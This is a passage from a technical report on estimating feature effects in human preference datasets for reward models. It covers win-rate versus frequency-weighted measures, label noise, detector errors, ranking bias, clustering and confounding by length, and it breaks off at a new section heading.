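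The table shows that ranking features by β already favours common ones. Direct suggestions have the largest coefficient even though narrative prose changes the win rate by 12 points more. Movva and colleagues describe the features with the largest coefficients as having the largest effects on preference, and they use this ranking to choose the top ten for their comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI. But they rank by the win-rate effect when they call refusal the top preference on LMArena. A reader who compares the two rankings could mistake a difference in frequency weighting for a difference in what annotators want.

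### What a model learns early and late

Developers often want a score that predicts what a model will learn. A reward model with one feature and one weight, θ, shows why either Δ or p × Δ can be the right score. The model scores a response θ higher if it has the feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training as logistic regression on differences in reward. Here that difference is θC, where C is the chosen response's feature value minus the rejected response's, so the penalty for a pair is −log σ(θC). The calculations below use this model and don't come from a published experiment.

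Training starts at θ = 0, where the model gives each response an even chance. The slope of the penalty there is −C/2 for a single pair and −p × Δ / 2 on average over the dataset. Gradient descent changes the weight by minus the learning rate times the average slope, so the first step is proportional to p × Δ, the frequency-weighted effect. Pairs that don't differ on the feature contribute nothing to this average, which is why a rare feature's weight changes slowly at first.

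If training continues until the penalty stops falling, the result no longer depends on frequency. The pairs that differ push the weight up or down until the model's predicted win rate equals the real one, w. The fitted weight is then the log-odds of that win rate:

θ = ln(w / (1 − w))

Doubling the number of pairs that differ would not change this weight if w stayed the same. For formatting on LMArena, an effect of +19 points corresponds to a win rate of 59.5% and a weight of 0.38. For refusal, the win rate is 34.5% and the weight is −0.64.

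The order of the two features therefore reverses during training. The table gives the size of each weight when a separate one-feature model learns each preference, using the whole dataset at every step and a learning rate of 1.

| Training | Formatting | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 step | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| After 10 steps | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| After 20 steps | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Fully fitted | 0.38 | 0.64 |

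At first the ranking follows p × Δ, and formatting is ahead. By step 20, formatting has nearly reached its final weight, while refusal is only a little more than halfway to its own. After that, refusal overtakes formatting.

Regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights, has a similar effect to stopping early. If the penalty is λθ²/2 and the weights are small, the fitted weight is approximately

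θ ≈ 2Δ × p / (p + 4λ)

When λ is much smaller than p, the fraction is close to 1 and frequency hardly matters. When λ is much larger than p, the weight is roughly proportional to p × Δ. In absolute value, refusal has a larger weight than formatting when λ is 0.01 (about 0.50 versus 0.35), but a smaller one when λ is 0.2 (about 0.10 versus 0.14).

Actual training usually falls between these extremes. Movva and colleagues trained their reward models for a single pass over the data, and Bhalla and colleagues did the same in their standard DPO runs on Dolci. A real model also has no separate weight for each feature, so a change that makes it favour headings will probably affect other things. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales steps according to the recent size of the gradients, so in a model with one weight per feature it would reduce the early advantage of frequent features.

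### Choosing a number for the question

The win-rate effect is the right measure for questions about pairs that differ in the feature, as with refusals of dangerous requests. It is also better for comparing annotators across datasets. A feature's prevalence depends mainly on the prompts and the method used to generate the responses, so two groups of annotators with identical tastes can produce very different frequency-weighted effects.

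The frequency-weighted effect suits questions about the dataset as a whole, such as how many labels would have to change to remove a preference. Swapping the label on a pair where the response with the feature won turns a win into a loss, which narrows the gap between wins and losses by two. In 100,000 pairs with LMArena's estimates, formatting has about 8,550 more wins than losses, so swapping about 4,275 labels would bring its effect to zero. Refusal has a gap of about 4,960 and would take about 2,480 swaps. This count treats all pairs alike, although some may affect a model much more than others.

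Frequency also limits how much a narrow preference can matter overall. Bhalla and colleagues say that the prompt clusters they identify often make up around 0.1% of the data, and that a cluster this small won't noticeably change the model's behaviour. Even if a feature appeared only in one such cluster and decided every pair in it, its frequency-weighted effect would be 0.1 points.

The explained variance, p × Δ², is useful for choosing a short list of features that together predict the labels well. It favours a strong effect on few pairs over a weak effect on many when both have the same p × Δ. A feature that differs in 10% of pairs with a 50-point effect explains 2.5% of the variance, while one that differs in 50% with a 10-point effect explains 0.5%. The strong effect explains more because it makes the labels on its pairs much easier to predict, whereas the weak one leaves every pair's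 label close to chance.

A similar issue arises when researchers evaluate whole models. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that, without further assumptions, only a form of win rate respects both the preferences in the data and how often each kind of response occurs.

### Averages within topics

A feature's frequency-weighted effect can be zero even if the dataset favors the feature on some prompts and disfavors it on others. Suppose half of the prompts are about mathematics, and chosen responses to them use headings 30 percentage points more often than rejected ones. In the other half, chosen responses use headings 30 points less often. Over the whole dataset, both the win-rate effect and the frequency-weighted effect are zero, but within each half, headings alone predict the label 65% of the time. Curci and colleagues make this point about their datasets, and give mathematical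 answer boxes and heading markers as examples of features that depend on the subject. A model can usually infer the subject from the prompt, so it can learn both preferences.

Goodfire's interactive viewer for Dolci measures differences between chosen and rejected responses by topic. Bhalla and colleagues describe the calculation. They apply an SAE with about 65,000 features to the responses themselves, not to an embedding of the difference, and check whether each feature is active on more than 1% of the tokens in each response. For a given feature, a pair scores +1 if only the chosen response passes this threshold, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise. If "differing" means that only one response passes the threshold, a feature's average score over a set of pairs is p × Δ.

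The threshold excludes a feature that is active on only one word of a long answer. The researchers also calculate a version that keeps the exact share of tokens, but they use it only to examine individual pairs, because large groups of features and very common ones can dominate it.

Separate results for so many features would be hard to read, so Bhalla and colleagues group features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters and average the scores within each one. If two of a cluster's 20 features pass the threshold only in the chosen response and the other 18 don't distinguish the responses, the pair scores 0.1 for that cluster. This averaging can make a strong preference for one narrow feature look weak.

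The researchers also divide the pairs into 512 topics according to what the two responses discuss, without using the labels. The median topic has 401 pairs. For each topic and feature cluster, they subtract the average score outside the topic from the average inside it. They also call this difference Δ, but it is between two frequency-weighted averages and is not a win-rate effect.

Subtracting the outside average corrects for features that lean towards the chosen side everywhere. If chosen responses are generally longer, for example, many features will be active in them more often. But it also removes real preferences that are the same in every topic. If annotators favoured bold text by 9 points in every topic, the inside and outside averages would both be 9 points, and the disparity would be zero in each topic. The measure is therefore good at finding where a preference is unusual, but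 it can't show how strong a preference is overall.

The viewer's default ranking of topics and response features also subtracts each topic's average disparity across features and each feature cluster's average disparity across topics. This leaves the disparity specific to each combination of topic and feature cluster, so a few topics with large disparities on almost every feature don't fill the top of the list. Developers can switch back to the original disparities.

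Goodfire describes the viewer as a predictive tool and says that strong signals show where DPO's gradient is most likely to change the model. The one-weight model gives some support for predicting from the average of chosen minus rejected, since its first gradient step is proportional to that average. But it doesn't support subtracting what happens in other topics, because the gradient also includes the part of a preference that is uniform across topics.

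The viewer also reports d, which is the disparity divided by its standard deviation. Goodfire's guide describes values of d around 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large. Another statistic, z, divides the disparity by its standard error, so it measures how clearly the disparity stands out from noise.

For a single feature, the standard deviation of the scores is close to √p when the average is small. Dividing p × Δ by it gives roughly √p × Δ, so d gives frequency about the same weight as a standardized coefficient does. When a topic is compared with the rest of the data, the standard deviation comes mostly from the rest, because a typical topic is a small part of the dataset.

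Suppose a feature's average score is 0.20 within a topic and 0.01 outside it, a disparity of 0.19. If responses outside the topic differ on the feature in 10% of pairs, the standard deviation is about 0.32 and d is about 0.6, a medium effect. If they differ in 40% of pairs, the standard deviation is about 0.63 and d is about 0.3, which is closer to small, even though the preference within the topic is the same.

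Bhalla and colleagues' other analysis, which starts from clusters of prompts, divides by the standard deviation earlier, before averaging each feature's difference between the chosen and rejected responses over the cluster. If the features were coded as +1, 0 or −1, a difference on a feature with 1% prevalence would count as about 10 units, and one on a feature with 25% prevalence as about 2. Rare features therefore have more influence on a cluster's score than they do in the analysis that starts from response features.

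The usual labels for d can also make an important preference look negligible. Calculating d for the LMArena features by comparing their averages with zero gives about 0.13 for formatting and about 0.12 for refusal. Both are below the guideline for a small effect, although refusing changes the win rate by 31 points. A feature that differed in only 4% of all pairs, but decided every one of those, would have a d of 0.2.

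## Statistical noise in effects, frequencies and rankings

The calculations so far have treated p and Δ as known, but in practice a researcher estimates both from a limited number of pairs. The labels contain mistakes, and so do the judgements about which response has the feature. Sampling error shrinks as the dataset grows, but these mistakes can bias the estimates however many pairs there are.

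### Sampling error

Suppose a dataset has N independent pairs. A share p of them differ on a feature, and the response with the feature wins a share w of those. The win-rate effect is 2w − 1, so its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) is twice that of the win rate:

SE(Δ) = 2√(w(1 − w) / (pN))

The frequency-weighted effect is the average of the pairs' scores of +1, −1 or 0. The squares of these scores average p, so their variance is p − p²Δ². This gives

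SE(p × Δ) = √((p − p²Δ²) / N)

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table applies these formulas to two features that Movva and colleagues report, as if each estimate came from 10,000 independent pairs with no adjustment for length. One feature, from PRISM, is answering questions about abortion with substantive information. The other, from LMArena, is Markdown formatting. Effects are in percentage points.

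| Feature | p | Pairs that differ | Δ | p × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive answers on abortion | 4% | 400 | +11 ± 10 | +0.44 ± 0.39 |
| Markdown formatting | 45% | 4,500 | +19 ± 3 | +8.55 ± 1.30 |

The interval on the abortion feature's win-rate effect is more than three times as wide as the one for formatting, because it rests on 400 pairs instead of 4,500. Its combined score still has the smaller error, because multiplying the effect by p also shrinks its uncertainty. The 9,600 pairs that don't differ on this feature all contribute exactly zero, so the score could not exceed 4 points even if the response with the feature won every time.

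The error is about 90% of the estimate for both of the abortion feature's numbers and about 15% for both of formatting's, so the rare preference is not better known. A small interval around p × Δ is good evidence that a feature has little overall weight in the dataset, but little evidence of how strongly annotators react when the feature appears. To estimate the abortion feature's win-rate effect to within 3 points, a developer would need about 105,000 pairs, or fewer if a larger share of them differed on that feature.

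Movva and colleagues leave out features with a prevalence below 5% when they compare datasets. With 10,000 pairs per dataset, the interval for a feature at that cut-off is still about ±9 points.

Ranking two features with similar scores takes more data than estimating either score. In Community Alignment, the frequency-weighted effects of direct suggestions and narrative prose differ in size by about 1 point (8.6 versus 7.7). With 10,000 pairs and independent errors, the interval on that difference would be about ±1.2 points, so another sample could reverse the order. With 200,000 pairs, the interval would be about ±0.3 points.

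### Errors in the labels

If random mistakes flip a share e of the labels, some wins become losses and some losses become wins. The measured win rate becomes w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e, and the measured win-rate effect is

Δ_measured = (1 − 2e) × Δ

With 10% of labels flipped, a 20-point effect looks like 16 points, and with 25% flipped it looks like 10. Prevalence doesn't change, so the frequency-weighted effect shrinks by the same factor. More pairs make the estimate more precise, but it still converges to the shrunken value.

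*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators may answer without having a preference. Their labels are effectively random, so about half of them are wrong. If 30% of labels are random, the share of wrong labels, e, is 15% and effects shrink by 30%.

Researchers can't observe e directly, but they can estimate it from how often people agree. If two annotators share the same underlying preference and each makes independent mistakes at rate e, they agree on a share A of pairs, where

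2A − 1 = (1 − 2e)²

The shrinkage factor is therefore √(2A − 1). Real differences in taste also lower agreement, so this calculation gives the mistake rate only if tastes do not differ.

Recent studies report different levels of agreement. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had at least three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The pairs were deliberately hard, because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56.0% of the time.

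Repeating a comparison with the same person rules out differences in taste between people as a cause of disagreement. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called a response "much better" (73.9%) than "slightly better" (58.6%). The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", so some changed answers may be ties rather than reversals.

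| Comparison | Agreement | Implied e | Effects shrink to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts on research reports | 71.4% | 17% | 65% of true size |
| Same person three days later | 68.0% | 20% | 60% |
| Two people on persuasiveness | 56.0% | 33% | 35% |

If LMArena votes were as noisy as the experts' labels, formatting's measured effect of 19 points would be about 29 points without the noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5–20% for e that covers most annotation noise, which would shrink effects to between 90% and 60% of their true size.

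Majority votes reduce this noise considerably. With three annotators who each err 17% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time, and effects keep 84% of their size. Under the same assumptions, a model that always predicted the shared preference would match about 92% of the majority labels. This exceeds the 71.4% agreement between individuals, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper bound for a model trained on their majority labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, well above the 56.0% agreement between two people.

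High agreement can also be misleading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. The calculation used only the three annotations that agreed most on each pair and excluded pairs where even those three differed widely, so the figure describes the cleaned data and not how reliably people choose. In *TaP* (2025), language models used as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human level, but annotators who share a bias will agree on the same mistakes.

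Data cleaning also affects comparisons between datasets. Movva and colleagues kept only Reddit pairs in which the preferred comment had at least 10 upvotes and at least twice as many as the other. PRISM participants rank four responses, and Movva and colleagues compared only the best with the worst. Removing close calls probably makes the measured effects larger, so a feature could have a larger measured effect on Reddit than on LMArena partly because the Reddit labels are cleaner.

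If annotators flip all pairs at the same rate, the order of features stays the same, but the real error rate probably varies between pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as a function of the pair's content. Suppose two features each have a true effect of 30 points, but annotators err on 5% of the pairs that differ on the first and 20% of the pairs that differ on the second, perhaps because those responses are long and technical. The measured effects would be 27 and 18 points.

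One remedy is to divide an effect by 1 − 2e, which increases its standard error by the same factor. Robust DPO, which the *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes, corrects the training loss similarly, by subtracting a multiple of the loss with the labels reversed and dividing the result by 1 − 2e. Both corrections depend on a good estimate of e. The uncorrected effect is better for predicting what ordinary training will teach a model, because the model learns from the same noisy labels.

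Researchers can also correct the labels. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that its model disagreed with, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. DPO gave better results on the flipped data than on the original. This suggests that the flips corrected more labels than they spoiled, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong. Flipping labels also changes the preferences measured in the data. If the model favours headings too much, it will tend to flip choices against headings, which will raise the measured effect of headings on win rate.

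### Errors in detecting the feature

The consequences of a detection error depend on its type. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs truly differ on a feature, and the response with the feature wins 650 of them. The table shows what a researcher would measure with different kinds of random error.

| Detector | Wins | Losses | p | Δ | p × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 650 | 350 | 10% | +30 | +3.0 |
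| 1,000 false positives | 1,150 | 850 | 20% | +15 | +3.0 |
| Misses half the real differences | 325 | 175 | 5% | +30 | +1.5 |
| Both of these errors | 825 | 675 | 15% | +10 | +1.5 |
| Wrong direction in 10% of real differences | 620 | 380 | 10% | +24 | +2.4 |

Random false positives add equal numbers of wins and losses. They raise a feature's prevalence and shrink its win-rate effect, leaving the product of the two unchanged. Random misses lower the product because they reduce prevalence without changing the win-rate effect. Attributing the feature to the wrong response is equivalent to flipping the preference label.

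The frequency-weighted effect is therefore safer to use when a detector flags too many responses, and the win-rate effect is safer when it flags too few. This holds only if the detector's errors are random. If a refusal detector also flags evasive answers, which voters may dislike for different reasons, the extra pairs will add a separate effect.

Movva and colleagues' fidelity scores roughly indicate how common these errors are. Each score is the correlation between a feature's activations and a language model's reading of the feature's description. The scores average 0.33 across all the SAE features, including those that WIMHF drops. If the dropped features score between zero and the cut-off of about 0.18, the remaining features average between 0.42 and 0.54.

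Even if all activations are equally strong, a fidelity of 0.33 can result from very different errors. If the SAE always has the right direction when the description applies, and its only errors are false positives, then the description applies to just 11% of the active pairs. The measured win-rate effect would be about a ninth of the described feature's, but the product would be correct if the other activations were unrelated to the choice. If the description instead applies to every active pair, the SAE has the direction right about two thirds of the time, and both measures are about a third of their true size. Real activations vary in strength and the language model also makes mistakes, so neither calculation is a good estimate for a particular feature, but they show why a researcher can't correct an effect using its fidelity alone.

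The fidelity score also can't reveal misses, because the language model checks only pairs on which the feature is active. WIMHF limits the number of active features, so if two responses differ in ten ways, the SAE will probably miss some of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models' internal activations fail to activate on text they should detect. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature and had it write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that also activated it. Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A feature can therefore seem clear from its examples and still miss most of the text it should detect.

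Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. To check that the new passages were good tests, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with real examples. They rated 79% indistinguishable, close to the 83% for passages that did activate the feature. But the researchers excluded rare features and those that depend on longer context, which removed 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest. The remaining features may therefore be easier to detect than average.

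The Dolci viewer's SAE is about as large as the smaller ones in this experiment, and it also processes each response separately. With that design, a sensitivity of 0.9 reduces the frequency-weighted effect by 10% if misses are random. Misses can also create false differences. If both responses have headings, there is an 18% chance that the detector detects them in only one. WIMHF's 32-feature SAE works on differences between embeddings, so these sensitivity figures may not apply to it.

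Misses may also follow a pattern. Tian and colleagues discuss feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" fails to activate because a narrower one such as "algebra" activates instead. In preference data, this would make the general preference look weaker and rarer than it is.

### Why the top of a ranking is too high

Even if every estimate is right on average, the largest ones are usually too high, because a feature can reach the top of a list through chance in the sample as well as through a large effect.

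Suppose 20 features each appear in 4% of 10,000 pairs and all have a true win-rate effect of 10 points. Each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, so the highest of the 20 will be about 19 points on average. A report that leads with this feature would overstate its effect by nearly a factor of two. Rankings by Δ are particularly prone to this error because rare features have the noisiest estimates. Ranking by p × Δ reduces the problem because a rare feature's small p keeps its score close to zero.

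Choosing features on one half of the data and estimating their effects on the other half reduces the risk of overstating effects that looked large by chance. Chance errors in the first half don't carry over to the second. Each half has fewer pairs, so standard errors are about 40% larger than with the full dataset, but fixing the list of features in advance leaves more data for estimation.

Steps that use the labels need separate data. WIMHF's SAE doesn't use the labels, so discovering features doesn't inflate the features' effects, but picking the ten with the largest coefficients does. Inverse Constitutional AI uses the labels to propose its principles, so it should propose them from different pairs than those used to measure their effects. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* separates its data this way in a similar method, having a language model propose features from some participants' choices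 and then testing a predictor that uses those features on other participants.

Choosing descriptions creates a smaller version of the same problem. WIMHF keeps the best of five descriptions for each feature and reports that description's fidelity on the same pairs used to choose it. With 300 pairs, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.06. If the five descriptions were equally good and their errors independent, the chosen description's score would be about 0.07 too high on average.

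Testing many features also produces false discoveries. Even if none of 32 independent features had any effect, at least one would have an 81% chance of passing an ordinary 5% test. The Bonferroni correction prevents this if it counts every test. Movva and colleagues tested whether effects in Community Alignment vary with annotators' country, age, gender, education and politics, and list 17 significant results after correcting for the number of features. If they tested all 31 features against all five characteristics, they ran 155 tests, and only 11 of the 17 results would survive a correction for all 155.

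Passing a corrected test shows that an effect probably isn't zero, but it doesn't fix the overestimate of the effect's size. A stricter threshold makes the overestimate worse for weak effects, because only the estimates most inflated by noise pass.

Shrinkage adjusts the size of noisy estimates by pulling them towards zero or towards the average feature. If true effects typically vary by s points around zero, a standard formula multiplies an estimate by s² / (s² + SE²), where SE is its standard error. With s = 10, an estimate of 11 points with a standard error of 5 for the abortion feature becomes about 9 points, while formatting's estimate of 19 points barely changes. Movva and colleagues use this idea to personalise predictions. They estimate how each annotator departs from the general preference using at most 16 of that person's conversations, and a penalty pulls the estimate towards the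 general value.

### Pairs that are not independent

The standard errors above assume that every pair provides independent evidence. In real datasets, one prompt may produce several pairs and one person may label hundreds. Someone who dislikes lists will tend to vote against them, so their twentieth vote adds less information than a vote from somebody new.

If each person contributes m relevant pairs and outcomes from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Suppose 500 people label 20 pairs each, and ρ is 0.1. If about nine of each person's pairs differ in a feature like formatting, the variance grows by a factor of 1.8, and the interval widens from about ±2.9 to ±3.9 points. The interval for a feature with 4% prevalence may hardly change if its 400 pairs are spread across 400 people, but it widens from ±10 to about ±17 points if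 they all come from 20 people.

A bootstrap can estimate the statistical noise in an effect. In the simplest version, a researcher draws pairs at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. They recalculate the effect on that sample, repeat both steps perhaps a thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If some annotators labelled several pairs, the researcher draws annotators instead and includes all of each one's pairs, as Movva and colleagues do for their personalisation results. The same method works for prompts that appear in several pairs. Recalculating the ranking for each sample also shows how often a feature stays in the top ten.

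The bootstrap doesn't correct for mistaken labels or faulty detection, because every new sample contains the same errors.

Treating votes from the same annotator as independent matters most when researchers compare groups of people. A person's country is the same for all their votes, so the evidence about country depends largely on how many people took part. The regressions that Movva and colleagues use for demographic differences have no term for the individual annotator, so their p-values are probably too small.

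If a dataset is split in half and the same person or prompt appears in both halves, the halves will agree more than two independent samples would. Movva and colleagues avoided this by dividing the annotators into two groups when they checked how much each preference varies between people. The two groups' rankings of 31 features had a correlation of 0.77. Lv and colleagues likewise divided their data by question. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, reports correlations of 0.966 and 0.975 between random halves of its human judgements. Aggregate preferences can evidently be very stable even when individual labels are noisy. But random label errors shrink effects in both halves, so a high correlation doesn't show that the effects are the right size.

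### The Dolci viewer's noise checks

Most of these problems affect Goodfire's viewer for the Dolci dataset. It can compare more than 400,000 combinations of 512 topics and 814 feature clusters. If none of them contained a real signal, about 21,000 would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level.

The viewer's z score is each disparity divided by its standard error, so unlike the effect size d, it grows with the number of pairs. A small effect of d = 0.2 gives a z of about 2 in a topic with 100 pairs and about 4 in one with 400, so ranking by z tends to place large topics higher.

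Goodfire warns users not to treat z as a literal p-value because the pairs are "coupled by construction", which inflates the absolute value of z. If a topic's 400 pairs contained only as much information as 133 independent ones, z would be too large by a factor of about 1.7, and a reported 3.5 should be about 2. Goodfire still recommends ranking by z, but that works well only if the inflation is similar across topics. A topic full of near-identical prompts could rank too high.

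The viewer also splits the dataset in half and recalculates each disparity in both halves. A tick means the sign is the same in both, and a cross means it differs, so the signal is probably noise. By default, the viewer shows only signals that pass this check and come from groups above a minimum size.

A combination with no real signal has a 50% chance of getting the same sign in both halves, so about 200,000 of the 400,000 would pass the sign check and receive a tick even if none had a real signal. The check is even weaker for large disparities, which users are most likely to look at. Because the two halves make up the full dataset, a disparity that is large overall will nearly always have the same sign in both, whether or not it is real. If the pairs were independent and chance alone produced a z of 2 on the full data, the signal would still pass about 95% of the time.

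A cross is therefore a good reason to ignore a signal, but a tick adds little evidence beyond a high z. Ranking the combinations on one half of the data and then checking the top-ranked ones in the other half would be a much stronger test. Signals produced by chance would then keep their sign only half the time, and their average size would fall to about zero.

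## Separating a feature's effect from correlated features

Checking a ranking on fresh data removes signals that arose by chance, but not those that recur in every sample because the feature correlates with something else that annotators reward.

Suppose that the longer response wins 70% of the time and that headings have no effect on the choice. Long responses have headings more often, so when two responses differ on headings, the one that has them is also the longer one in 80% of pairs. It wins 70% of those pairs and 30% of the rest:

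0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.62

The measured win-rate effect of headings is 62% minus 38%, or 24 points, although the true effect is zero. The measured effect comes from length, a confounder that is correlated with headings and also affects the choice. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder in a causal diagram of reward modelling.

With 100 pairs that differ on headings, the 95% interval would be 24 ± 19 points. With 10,000 it would be 24 ± 2, so more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Multiplying by prevalence can also rank a false effect on a common feature above a real effect on a rarer one. If 45% of pairs differ on headings, the false 24-point effect becomes 10.8 points after weighting, while a real 50-point preference on a feature that differs in 10% of pairs becomes 5.

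*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label conveys at most one bit of information. A reward model may therefore attribute the choice to any feature that happens to differ in the same direction as the one that decided it.

### Holding length constant

The simplest correction is to separate the pairs in which the response with headings is longer from those in which it is shorter. In both groups, the longer response wins 70% of the time, so headings add nothing to the effect of length. A regression makes this comparison across all pairs at once. With a term for each feature, it gives length a weight of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and headings a weight of zero.

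Movva and colleagues report that "length-like" features show up as preferences when their regressions leave out the word-count term. With that term, each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount, so the difference between 50 and 100 words counts the same as the difference between 500 and 550, though readers would probably notice only the first. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the logarithm of the word count instead, which makes the first difference about seven times as large as the second.

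If a regression assumes the wrong shape for length's effect, it attributes some of that effect to features correlated with length. This may have happened on Tulu, a public mixture of preference data, where WIMHF reports an effect of −34 points for "provides a short, minimal response" even though the regression holds the word-count difference constant. Another explanation is that the short replies lacked substance. Estimating the effect separately within groups of pairs that have similar length differences would help distinguish the two explanations.

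Other confounders remain even after controlling for length. WIMHF estimates each published win-rate effect in a separate regression that controls only for length, so each estimate may include the effects of other features in the list and of properties the SAE did not find, such as factual accuracy.

Chen and colleagues control for more variables in PRISM, where participants rated up to four models' answers to the same opening prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. One regression includes twelve features of the text, the model that wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen. A one-standard-deviation increase in length is associated with 5.56 more rating points. Lists and headings are still associated with 1.93 more points when length and the other features are held constant, so in PRISM, at least, formatting is not merely a proxy for length. Language that refuses or disclaims is associated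 with 2.14 fewer points. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the association with length was only 1.84 points. This suggests that even the larger regression's estimate for length may partly reflect some other advantage of the models that write long answers, although later turns may differ in other ways too.

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the prompt can't directly favour one of them. But prompt type can still be correlated with users' preferences, because people choose what to ask. If people who like short answers mostly ask about code, the data will show a preference for short answers on coding prompts that comes from those users rather than the subject. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this by varying how often a user's objective matches the type of prompt they write. A match rate of 50% makes prompt type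 random and removes the confounding. At 100%, users with one objective never write the other type of prompt, so no regression on those data could separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the prompt type.

### Features that overlap

Even when the analyst has measured length, the regression can separate the effect of headings from that of length only by using pairs in which the response with headings is shorter, which make up 20% of the pairs in the constructed example. Features that rarely vary separately are collinear, and their individual effects are hard to estimate.

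The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the cost:

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features in the regression can predict. Correlation with those features multiplies the feature's standard error by the square root of the VIF. The table applies this to the headings example, coding both features by direction. The formula is exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.

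| Response with headings is longer in | Correlation | VIF | Standard error grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0 | 1.0 | ×1.0 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.6 | ×1.25 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5.3 | ×2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 25 | ×5.0 |

Analysts often treat a variance inflation factor (VIF) above 5 or 10 as a warning. When headings and length overlap by 80%, the problem is mild, and a larger dataset makes up for it. At 99%, the regression may attribute most of the effect to headings in one sample and to length in the next. The estimate of their combined effect can be precise even when the division between them is close to arbitrary.

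This complicates the comparison between WIMHF and Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), in which adding ICAI's principles to the regressions reduced the number of significant WIMHF features from 43 of 50 to 34. The 43 were significant even though each dataset's regression already included all ten of its WIMHF features and length.

Losses of significance varied by dataset and method. On LMArena, all seven significant WIMHF features stayed significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the number of significant WIMHF features fell from eight to four, while all eight ICAI principles stayed significant. On Community Alignment, ICAI lost the most, falling from five significant principles to one.

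A feature can lose significance in a joint regression because another feature fully accounts for its association with the labels, or because the two overlap so much that the standard errors are too large for either to reach significance. Movva and colleagues don't report variance inflation factors, so readers can't tell from the count of 34 how many of the nine lost features were redundant and how many were only hard to separate.

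Overlap also makes it wrong to add scores from separate regressions. In the constructed example, length has an effect of 40 points and headings appear to have one of 24. Adding them to get 64 counts the 24 points twice, because they are already part of the 40. Someone who knows both features predicts the winner 70% of the time, the same as someone who knows only length.

PKU-SafeRLHF has a realistic case. Three of its WIMHF features describe going along with harmful requests:

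| Feature | Δ | p | p × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% | −9.2 |
| Gives advice on committing or concealing wrongdoing | −30 | 19% | −5.7 |
| Fulfils a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing | −21 | 16% | −3.4 |

The scores add up to −18.2 points, which would be the right total if no two of the features were ever active on the same pair. If the second and third were active only where the first is, the total would be −9.2. The descriptions are so alike that some overlap is likely, but we can't tell how much from prevalences alone.

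Double counting isn't always this serious. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variation in ratings of the same prompt different groups of features explain. The model and the screen position explain 19.5%. Adding seven features designed to match qualities that a survey had asked about, such as coherence, raises this to 22.6%, a gain of 3.1 points. Adding five features that the survey had left out instead, including length and formatting, raises it to 23.1%, a gain of 3.6 points. Adding both groups raises it to 25.6%, a gain of 6.1 points. The separate gains sum to 6.7 points, which overstates the joint contribution by only about a tenth. Measuring the overlap requires a regression that includes all the features.

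### When a control removes too much

Adding more controls can also give a wrong answer. Worked examples, for instance, make a response longer. Suppose annotators prefer responses with worked examples only because they are longer. As with headings, the response with examples could be longer in 80% of pairs, and the longer response could win 70% of the time.

The win-rate effect is again 24 points, and a regression that controls for length again reduces it to zero. But here, adding examples to a response would raise its chance of winning by 24 points, because it would make the response longer. Statisticians call length a mediator and distinguish the total effect of examples (24 points) from the direct effect that remains when length stays fixed (zero). Controlling for a mediator removes part of the effect the analyst wanted to measure.

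No test on these labels can determine whether length merely accompanies a feature or is part of how the feature affects preferences, because the data are the same in both cases. The analyst has to decide from knowledge of how the responses were produced.

For many features, length is probably partly a confounder and partly something readers use to judge the feature itself. Chen and colleagues found that participants rated longer chosen responses as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Length correlated more strongly with perceived factuality than did the feature designed to capture it, a count of numbers and names per 100 words. If readers judge informativeness partly by length, then holding length constant removes some of what "gives substantive information" means to them. A developer can publish the effect with and without the length control, and read the response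 pairs if the two results differ widely.

### Sustainability and sexual content

Two of WIMHF's findings show how hard it can be to tell what a measured preference is about.

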